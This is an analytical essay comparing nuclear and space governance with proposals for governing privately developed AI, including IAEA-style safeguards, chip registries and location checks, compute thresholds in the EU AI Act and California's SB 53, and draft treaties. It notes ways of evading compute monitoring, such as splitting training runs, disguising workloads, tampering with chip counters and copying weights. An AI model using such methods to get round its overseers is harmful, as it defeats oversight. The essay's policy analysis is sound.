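# Whether governance built for state-scale technologies works when private firms can build comparable capabilities

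## How nuclear and space programmes were governed, and what their rules assumed

Nuclear weapons and crewed space flight began as government programmes. Governments paid for them, owned the results, and wrote the laws and treaties that still control both technologies. Those rules assumed that only a government could build such things, which hardly needed stating at the time. Private firms, by contrast, built the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems with private capital. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 came from industry.

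Rules written for government bomb and rocket programmes are difficult to apply to companies with comparable means. In 1946 the US Congress banned private ownership of plants that could produce bomb material. The ban took almost nothing from anyone, because the government already owned the plants that mattered. A similar law for AI would affect companies that already have shareholders, customers and data centres, and some of those companies would be outside the jurisdiction of the government that passed it.

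Here, a technology is state-scale if only a national government could pay for and organise its first versions. A governance regime is the set of treaties, laws, agencies and inspection practices that control a technology.

### Why the first programmes needed a state

America's Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and its Apollo programme landed astronauts on the Moon. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, compared their costs for the Congressional Research Service, using the same method for both. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* covers more of the spending on Apollo, and TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) gives a rough present-day total for the bomb.

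| Measure | Manhattan Project (1942–46) | Apollo (1960–73) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars of the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion | Stine |
| Dollars of the time, wider count | – | $25.8 billion | The Planetary Society |
| 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | Stine |
| Present-day dollars | about $36 billion | $309 billion | TechRadar; The Planetary Society |
| Share of US GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | Stine |
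| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | Stine |

The two Apollo totals are closer than they look. The Planetary Society's total includes $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead, which probably explains most of the difference in original dollars. The rest comes from seventeen more years of inflation and the choice of index. The Planetary Society used NASA's index for aerospace projects, which has risen faster than the general price index used for Stine's figure.

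The comparison with private firms depends more on whether cost is measured in dollars or as a share of GDP. The whole Manhattan Project cost $36 billion in today's money, which a handful of large companies could pay. The figure is much higher when scaled to the economy. Berg and Ho (2025) calculate in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that the project's 0.4 per cent share of US GDP would now be about $122 billion in a single year. Private industry has passed that share too. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, although that is spending by a whole industry rather than one project.

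Very little of the Manhattan Project's money went on the science people remember it for. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, found that about 80 per cent paid for plants to make fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the weapons, took 4 per cent. K-25, a uranium plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, cost $512 million, about seven times as much as Los Alamos. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* divides the spending up to August 1945 by the four bombs it produced and arrives at $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. A fifth bomb would have cost less than that average, because nearly three-quarters of the money had gone into building a production system that could make more.

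Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was arguably more an industrial project than a scientific one, and uses this to explain why Germany never came close to having a bomb. German physicists were wrong about several things and behind on others, but their understanding was not far off, whereas Germany had no programme close to industrial production.

Apollo's money also went largely on hardware, with $9.4 billion spent on Saturn rockets and $8.1 billion on spacecraft. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, notes that NASA then had no commercial aerospace market to buy from and lacked much of the physical infrastructure it uses today. NASA's civil-service workforce grew from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 by 1964.

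Companies stayed out because of the expense and because they had no market. The government was the customer for both programmes, as Stine notes, and a private investor who had financed a bomb or a Moon landing would have had no other buyer. The state could also spend in ways that no board of directors would have tolerated. The first estimate for the bomb, covering 1942 to 1944, was about $148 million. When costs ran far beyond it, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding in February 1944, though they knew almost nothing about the project.

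Private industry still took part. The chemical company Du Pont designed and built three of the project's heavy-water plants, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists alone would have produced no bomb. But firms worked as contractors on terms set by a single customer, the government. A government can control a contractor by writing its demands into the contract, but it can't do this with a company that develops a technology on its own account for the open market.

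### Why expensive technologies spread slowly

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains why some military innovations reach every army within a decade while others stay with a few states for generations. Under his adoption-capacity theory, a state adopting a new way of fighting needs money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. The more money or organisational change an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads.

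The main financial factor in an innovation's spread is the cost of each unit. *Book Review*, a notice of Horowitz's volume, summarises his argument that a high financial requirement slows the spread and makes a state less likely to attempt the innovation, while a technology with civilian uses costs the adopter less than a purely military one. Organisational requirements are harder to measure, but the aircraft carrier illustrates them. The British navy, which invented the carrier in 1918, was the best in the world at using battleships, so it at first saw the carrier as a platform for planes that would spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies treated the carrier as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare.

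Nuclear weapons were near the top of the financial scale because they needed enormous plants, and nobody had a civilian business that would have paid for those plants first. They spread slowly, as the theory predicts. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recalls President Kennedy's prediction that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the weapons by the 1970s. Only ten states have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal.

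Cost alone cannot explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Vermeer also observes that dozens of nations could make or acquire them and have not done so. The price of an enrichment plant was enough to deter a poor country in 1955, but not a rich industrial country some decades later. The rich country's restraint needs another explanation, such as alliances, treaties, or fear of how its neighbours would respond. Adoption-capacity theory explains why governments had time to build a regime, but explains less about why the regime lasted.

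### Monopoly at home, treaties abroad

The United States began with ownership. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress set up a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and made it the exclusive owner of every facility that could produce enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time. All such material in the country became the Commission's property, including anything that a private researcher might lawfully produce. Anyone who wanted to transfer or export uranium or thorium after it left the ground needed a licence, except for trivial quantities. (Licensing, here and later, means a rule that forbids an activity until an authority permits it on stated conditions.)

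Congress applied the same approach to knowledge. The Act created a category of "restricted data", which covered information about making weapons, producing fissionable material and using it for power. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful solely for making bomb material or weapons, and the Act revoked existing patents of that kind, with compensation. Before the Commission could approve even a civilian use, it had to report to Congress on the likely social, political, economic and international effects, then wait until Congress had sat for ninety days. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) calls the outcome "a virtual Government monopoly". It lasted until a second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, opened the field to industry.

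While Congress was finishing this law, American diplomats were offering to hand much of the same monopoly to an international body. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the proposal in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. The plan called for ownership because the American officials who developed the idea that spring doubted that inspection would be enough. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and inspectors visiting a national plant might learn too late that material had been diverted to weapons.

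The plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about sequence and enforcement. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working, and it wanted no state to be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to surrender its veto. The UN commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The text of the 1946 Act still reflects the hope for international control. Congress provided that any later international agreement would override the Act wherever the two conflicted, and that the ban on sharing industrial know-how with other nations would hold until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

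The arrangements that governments agreed on were more modest and left the plants in national hands. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted those safeguards, while the five states that had already exploded a bomb kept their weapons. From 1974, a group of supplier countries also restricted transfers of nuclear materials. Vermeer judges the record mixed. He thinks Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up proliferation but also produced many of the most important elements of the later control regime.

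The parties to all of these arrangements are states. For a company that enriches uranium, its government signs the treaty with the IAEA and then has to make the company comply.

### The four conditions

Four conditions made this kind of control workable. Few actors could afford the technology, and it needed a scarce input that outsiders could count. A state was responsible for everyone who had the technology, and the states that mattered either agreed or could compel the rest.

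Negotiators could write rules around named parties because there were few actors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could divide the world into five nuclear-armed states and all others because only five states had nuclear weapons in 1968. A similar treaty would not work for a technology with thousands of owners, since negotiators could not list them all and inspectors could not visit them all.

A controllable input is a scarce physical thing that a technology needs and that outsiders can count. Fissile material is the standard example. The 1946 Act let the Commission distribute it to researchers and hospitals, provided that no applicant received enough to build a bomb. This rule makes sense only because a bomb needs a minimum quantity and officials can weigh what they hand out. Knowledge is harder to control. According to Wellerstein, physicists all over the world already knew the basic ideas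 behind chain reactions and enrichment before Hiroshima, and the official American history of the project focused on physics because the physics was not very secret. It left out the metallurgy, the chemistry and the construction of the plants.

State responsibility is the rule that a state answers internationally for certain acts, including some by private parties. Space law has the clearest version. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a government must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space, so that a foreign government with a complaint about a private satellite knows which government to contact.

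Governance suffered most visibly when the states that mattered did not agree. The Baruch Plan had majority support, a detailed design and an input that could be controlled, but it failed because the Soviet Union, which could build its own bomb, refused to join. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty had less ambitious terms and the support of both Washington and Moscow, which could put pressure on their allies.

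Vermeer, who compared nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, reaches something close to the first half of this list. He argues that a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that people can monitor and control. The conditions about states rest on thinner evidence, the contrast between the plan that failed and the treaty that passed. The nuclear case also met all four conditions at the same time for most of its history, so it cannot show which of them a regime could do without. Later sections test the conditions one at a time, using technologies that met only some of them.

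### Two ways for private actors to catch up

Private actors can acquire a state-scale technology either because private capital has grown to the size of a state programme or because the capability has become cheap enough for ordinary buyers. These two cases call for different rules, though people often treat them as one under the heading of "private AI".

Developers produce an AI model by training it. They run a very large number of examples through a computer program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs improve. The computing work that this takes is known as compute, and the unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The total for a training run is a simple product:

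total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time × share of capacity in use

Berg and Ho imagine a national project that spends $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of today's GDP as NASA received at its peak. They estimate that the project's machines could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP) in 100 days at 40 per cent of capacity. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, several thousand times less. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

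If private capital grows to state scale, most of the old conditions still hold. The actors are few, and what they build is large and hard to hide. A training run at the top of Berg and Ho's range would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. A government can find such a site, count its chips and require its owner to hold a licence. But the government no longer owns the plant and is no longer the only customer, so the problem is how to exercise authority over a small number of powerful companies, some of them under foreign governments.

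A fall in price does more damage, because the actors are no longer few and counting loses much of its value. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of the rifle, which factories and mass production turned from a craft weapon for a few specialised troops into standard equipment. Since nobody can license every workshop, the remaining option is adaptation, which means strengthening defences to limit the harm from a capability that has already spread, instead of restricting access to it.

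In 2018 Horowitz thought that AI might either spread widely or remain concentrated. It resembles the combustion engine or electricity more than it resembles a weapon, and if commercial firms kept driving its development, military uses would spread quickly and leaders would struggle to keep an advantage. If only the wealthiest companies and countries could afford the computing power behind new systems, their advantage would grow. He presented these as alternative futures, but they can also happen together, with the newest capability becoming more expensive while last year's becomes cheaper. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and its availability to less wealthy actors. Its length determines how long a rule aimed at a few large firms can remain effective.

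When a company publishes a model's weights, others can gain the same capability almost immediately. The company spends heavily on training, while everyone else pays only for the download and a machine to run the model on. A licensing requirement for large training runs would have applied to the company before it trained the model, but no regulator can recall the copies after release.

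## The view that controlling scarce inputs still works

Supporters of input control want to restrict access to AI chips as nuclear governance restricts access to fissile material. A company that wants to train a frontier model must buy or rent many thousands of specialised chips, much as a state that wants a bomb must obtain fissile material. A government can control who gets those chips before there is a model to publish. If governments know where the chips are and decide who may have them, it matters much less whether the owner is a ministry or a company.

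In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) explains why chips are a better target for regulation than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer, and officials can count operations to get a rough measure of capability. Very few factories make the chips. In 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated production of the most advanced ones, and Samsung and Intel were the only other companies making them. A government that can influence those suppliers has less need to search for every buyer.

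The best-known argument for controlling scarce inputs is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to make a model and its scores on standard tests, and they note that leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. But the correlation applies to making new models and has little bearing on what someone could do with a finished model and a few chips, so their plan also covers the security of model weights.

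### How nuclear safeguards work

IAEA safeguards are largely a form of bookkeeping. In a state that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, they cover all peaceful nuclear material. According to the Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2021), the state sets up a national accounting system, declares its initial stock and the design of its facilities, and then reports imports, exports and changes in stock. Backovsky and Bryson point out in *Going Nuclear?* that the agency can audit private installations as well as public ones.

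Inspectors then check whether the accounts balance. For each accounting period they compare what a plant should hold with what it does hold:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg, ships 50 kg and then measures 407 kg. The missing 3 kg may be residue in the pipes or a measurement error, or somebody may have taken it. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists several ways to hide a diversion, such as falsifying records, substituting dummy fuel, or borrowing material from another plant during inspections.

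Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras to show whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents. It counts 25,600 seals and 1,414 cameras in use, and 1,353 facilities and other locations under safeguards. During inspections, staff measure the radiation from containers, take samples for laboratory analysis and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work. This work took about 270 inspectors and cost €148 million in 2020.

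No measurement is perfect, so the agency needs to know how large a loss matters. It defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. This amount allows for material wasted in manufacturing. The deadline for detecting a loss is shorter when the material is closer to being usable in a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb components | Deadline for detecting a loss |
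|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

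When a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA's director general reports the case to a board of 35 governments, which can refer it to the UN Security Council. The agency can't punish anyone. Inspectors also can't find an undeclared plant by auditing declared material. After Iraq's secret programme came to light in 1991, governments drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. It is now in force in 140 states.

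### The same steps applied to chips

Each step has a proposed counterpart for AI.

| Safeguards step | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The state reports stocks, plants and transfers | Owners register large clusters, and sellers report who buys each chip |
| Balancing the accounts | Measured stock against recorded stock | Chips found against chips registered, and chip time used against training runs reported |
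| Seals and cameras | On containers and in storage areas | In data centres and on chips, with remote checks of each chip's location |
| Inspection | Visits, samples and surface wipes | Visits, live video tours and electricity readings |
| Significant quantity | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | A number of floating-point operations |

The register is the easiest part to build. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that sellers apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Officials would also watch old chips being scrapped, so that owners could not record them as scrapped and then sell them.

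A location check uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server, and using several servers in different places narrows the area. The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem more distant, but cannot speed one up. The method works only if the owner cannot copy the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this technique as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive.

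Checking what the chips have been doing is much harder. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power and network traffic for billing. Researchers have used such data to train software that recognises AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work. Regulators cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation by electricity use alone. Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. Until then, regulators have to rely largely on what developers report.

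### Where chips differ from uranium

The IAEA can end safeguards on nuclear material once a reactor has consumed it or once nobody could practicably recover it. Computing does not use up a chip. The same chip can train a forbidden model one month and forecast the weather the next, so inspectors would have to keep track of it for its whole working life.

A chip also keeps no record of its past work once its owner has cleared its memory, whereas particles wiped from a surface in an enrichment plant may reveal what the plant has produced. Accounting for chips can therefore show that none has gone missing, but it cannot show how the owner used them, which is the more important question.

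Inspectors can weigh a stock of plutonium on a given day, but compute accumulates over time, so a small cluster that runs for long enough can do the same work as a large one. A developer can also split the work into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. In theory, its developers could have hidden the training by running it as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

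Model weights also differ from plutonium in how they can be stolen. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the owner with 8 kg less, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original. The thief can then make any number of further copies, and counting chips would not reveal the theft.

These differences weaken the comparison, but it still holds. Ansari argues that hardware controls need only meet the IAEA's standard, under which cheating leaves evidence. A national laboratory could open up and alter a single chip, but altering thousands one at a time would be implausibly expensive. The greater danger is that a state would add a hidden flaw at the factory, which would affect a whole production run.

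Chips could also give governments a power they never had over uranium, because some designs would let an authority switch a chip off remotely. The IAEA cannot shut down a member's reactor. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist an arrangement that gives this control to the few countries that produce them, above all the United States.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have already adopted a weaker form of the idea of a significant quantity. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model does not belong in the category.

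California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

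Both laws use the threshold to determine which companies must give the government information and take precautions, but neither requires a company to get permission to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) calls this use of a threshold an "initial filter" for models that may carry high risk. Training compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it while planning a training run, before anyone can test what the model can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) adds that tests of dangerous abilities can miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

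A threshold is harder to set for AI than for plutonium, because physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a given capability falls as methods improve. Regulators have to raise the threshold as leading developers spend more if they want to cover only the leading models, but lower it if they want to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which the European Commission can do without a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues would tie such changes to performance, so that the threshold falls when a model matches earlier results with less compute.

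Both laws also depend on figures that companies report about themselves. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check those figures.

### Proposals for agencies and treaties

The call for an "IAEA for AI" came partly from the industry. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the agency as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the following month that he would favour an AI agency inspired by it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested later that year that the world might one day need an equivalent body to audit AI systems. None of these remarks settled what an inspector would count, and the chip proposals are meant to fill that gap.

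Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines such an agency with a "Secure Chips Agreement". The Non-Proliferation Treaty rewarded restraint with help in peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield would instead let countries that commit to secure practices and pass inspection buy large quantities of the most advanced chips. Companies would then have a commercial reason to want their governments to comply, which is perhaps the proposal's main attraction where private firms lead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cautions that although governments value the nuclear and chemical agencies' inspections, the agencies' rules are difficult to enforce when relations between major powers are bad.

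*Superintelligence Strategy* focuses more on terrorists than on states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that any AI company could keep its secrets from a superpower without crippling itself, so they aim to keep chips and dangerous model weights away from weaker groups. They think the United States and China could cooperate on this, as the United States and Russia did to secure nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. They would not require AI developers themselves to hold a licence, because good practice changes too quickly, and they prefer to make developers liable for harm.

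The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, thinks that building superintelligence with present methods would probably cause human extinction, and it wants development halted. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) had already drafted a treaty based on such a cap. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's Barnett and Scher (2025) argued that governments should first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring they would need to stop development if they chose to.

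In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this into a full treaty text. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Member states would trace existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site.

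An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. Sixteen of them running at 40 per cent of capacity would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about 18 days to reach 10²². The limit on chips therefore supports the ban quite well but does little for the approval rule, which a small company could break with equipment it was allowed to keep.

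The draft treaty would also ban some research into better algorithms, because if methods kept improving, a fixed limit on compute would allow ever more capable models. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is a large concession for supporters of input control, because it means that control of chips cannot last unless governments also control ideas. In nuclear governance, controlling the material made it less important to control what physicists knew. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they cannot predict how well it would prevent secret projects.

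Work in 2026 has concentrated on verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the technical means of enforcing an agreement through hardware. It covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, and it leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines the ban on research. It points out that using AI to do the forbidden research would probably require both unmonitored chips and a capable model's weights, so a government that secured either would make evasion harder. But it predicts that AI companies' security would fail against a well-equipped state.

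### What researchers use the nuclear analogy for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works fall into four groups, covering the early years of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

Hatz found that few of these authors want to copy a nuclear institution outright. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry between states. Others look for mistakes to avoid, and often cite the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to preserve American dominance. Others use nuclear history to make radical ideas easier to discuss. If governments once seriously considered international ownership of uranium mines, a proposal for international control of chips seems less outlandish.

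The works that discuss an IAEA for AI mostly stress its limits. They cite the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the role of private companies, and the lack of a shared shock comparable to Hiroshima. Several focus on chips for these reasons. Mauricio Baker, for example, concluded from the history of arms control that verification for AI might become manageable if it concentrated on hardware and governments prepared the methods in advance.

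The review gives input control qualified support. Many of the researchers it covers reject a simple copy of the IAEA and then settle on controlling chips. The review can't show how widespread that opinion is, because Hatz included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case and examined a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. A researcher who thought the comparison worthless would have had little reason to write such a paper.

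### When civilian and military uses look alike

The history of arms control is a harder test of this view. Almost every military technology has civilian counterparts, yet governments have limited some military technologies and not others. Scholars of arms control explain the difference partly by how easily an inspector can tell forbidden activity from permitted activity, and partly by how much other information an inspection would reveal.

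Weapons are easier to limit when they look different from technology built for other purposes, as long-range missiles show. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on them, but military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked for extensive inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The two governments could now tell them apart by satellite, and they agreed on limits that did not require inspectors on the ground.

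Peaceful and military nuclear work remained hard to distinguish. Röhrlich observes that most nuclear crises have centred on a dispute about where the line lay, and that governments drew it by negotiation. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy. Inspectors at an enrichment plant learn little about a country's banks, hospitals or tank factories, so governments could accept close inspection. By contrast, attempts to restrict anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War failed because the weapons resembled ordinary spacecraft and inspection would have exposed other military and commercial secrets.

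AI resembles the anti-satellite case more than the nuclear one. The same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and the work looks much alike from outside. One data centre may serve a bank, a hospital and a defence ministry. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell what the chips were doing might also see the customers' data and the developer's most valuable trade secrets. Private ownership makes this problem worse, because a company may fear its commercial rivals more than it fears a foreign government.

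The problem is less severe for some checks than for others. An inspector can count chips, or confirm which country they are in, without reading the data they process. The largest training clusters are also few and easy to spot. Rules about who may own chips, and how many, therefore resemble agreements that governments have reached before. Rules about what owners may compute would resemble those agreements only if the chips could prove compliance without revealing the work. Ansari found that the devices for doing this, which a treaty would need most, are among the furthest from being ready.

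## The view that spread cannot be stopped and society must adapt

Chip controls apply before a model exists. A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and several writers think governments should prepare for its spread instead of trying to prevent it. One of them is Michael Horowitz, whose adoption-capacity theory explains why nuclear weapons spread so slowly. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), he and Lauren Kahn argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in the ways that matter most for control, and that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical measures. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did.

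The argument against trying to deny others access to AI models has four premises. People can copy models, models have general uses, their value increases gradually, and the companies that build them want many customers. Each premise counts against a different kind of control, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Why denial might fail

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel. Its members supply materials to countries that want nuclear energy and refuse those that want weapons, which works only while nobody can get the materials elsewhere. They see no equivalent material for AI. Chips come closest, since even TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce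 the number of chips a developer needs. The finished model is software, which people can copy indefinitely.

It is nearly certain that nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights. The claim that governments will also lose control of chips is a forecast, and it depends on how fast China's industry catches up. Smuggling shows only that some chips get past the controls. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls delay competitors but deny that the controls can stop the spread altogether.

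Because AI has so many uses, denying access to it means giving up many benefits. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so most countries lose little when they accept limits on enrichment. A rule strict enough to keep a capable model from criminals would also keep it from hospitals and banks. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model often has no information about who is using it. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster, so they would put the defence where the email arrives, in mail filters and web browsers.

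The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, compares AI to industrialisation for the same reason. Free societies regulated particular dangerous uses of industrial technology rather than letting the government requisition factories. Patel would do the same with AI, starting with acts such as cyberattacks that are already crimes when people commit them.

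The less familiar premise is that AI resembles machine guns or electricity, in that a better version is worth more. Nuclear weapons are different because even one crude bomb changes a country's standing in the world. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a follower with a slightly worse AI model has most of what it needs. If freely available models are good enough for most business, most crime and core military work such as logistics and intelligence, then controlling a few leading companies will not prevent the uses that governments worry about.

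But the gradual growth of AI's value can also be an argument for controls. A non-proliferation regime has failed to stop a country once that country gets a bomb, whereas a chip control that keeps a rival a year behind has achieved something even if the rival keeps advancing. Horowitz and Kahn also allow an exception for superintelligence, which might give its creator a permanent lead, though they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. Much of their disagreement with MIRI, whose draft treaty would halt development, is over that judgement.

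The last premise, commercial incentives, is the one most closely tied to private ownership. Governments that built nuclear bombs had no reason to sell them to the public, but AI companies need customers to recover their costs. Rebecca Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies to an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. One person's decision to release a model could harm millions, although the harm would come later and through other people's use of the model.

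However, a company can sell access to its model without giving the model away. Most leading developers do this, keeping the weights on their own computers, and they can withdraw access from a customer who misuses it. The profit motive therefore explains why use of AI spreads so quickly, but the weights spread only when a developer publishes them or someone steals them.

Some critics also doubt that the nuclear regime succeeded as well as its admirers say. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian translation, attributes much of the nuclear restraint to pressure, force and cost. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's and Syria's, and Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined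 to have it and got it. China and France, which already had it, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992.

The essay treats nuclear history as an inspiration for AI governance but rejects it as a template. Its examples weaken the case for copying the IAEA more than the case for controls in general, since pressure from a powerful state and high cost can also limit spread. They do suggest that inspectors alone would achieve little.

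### How adaptation is meant to work

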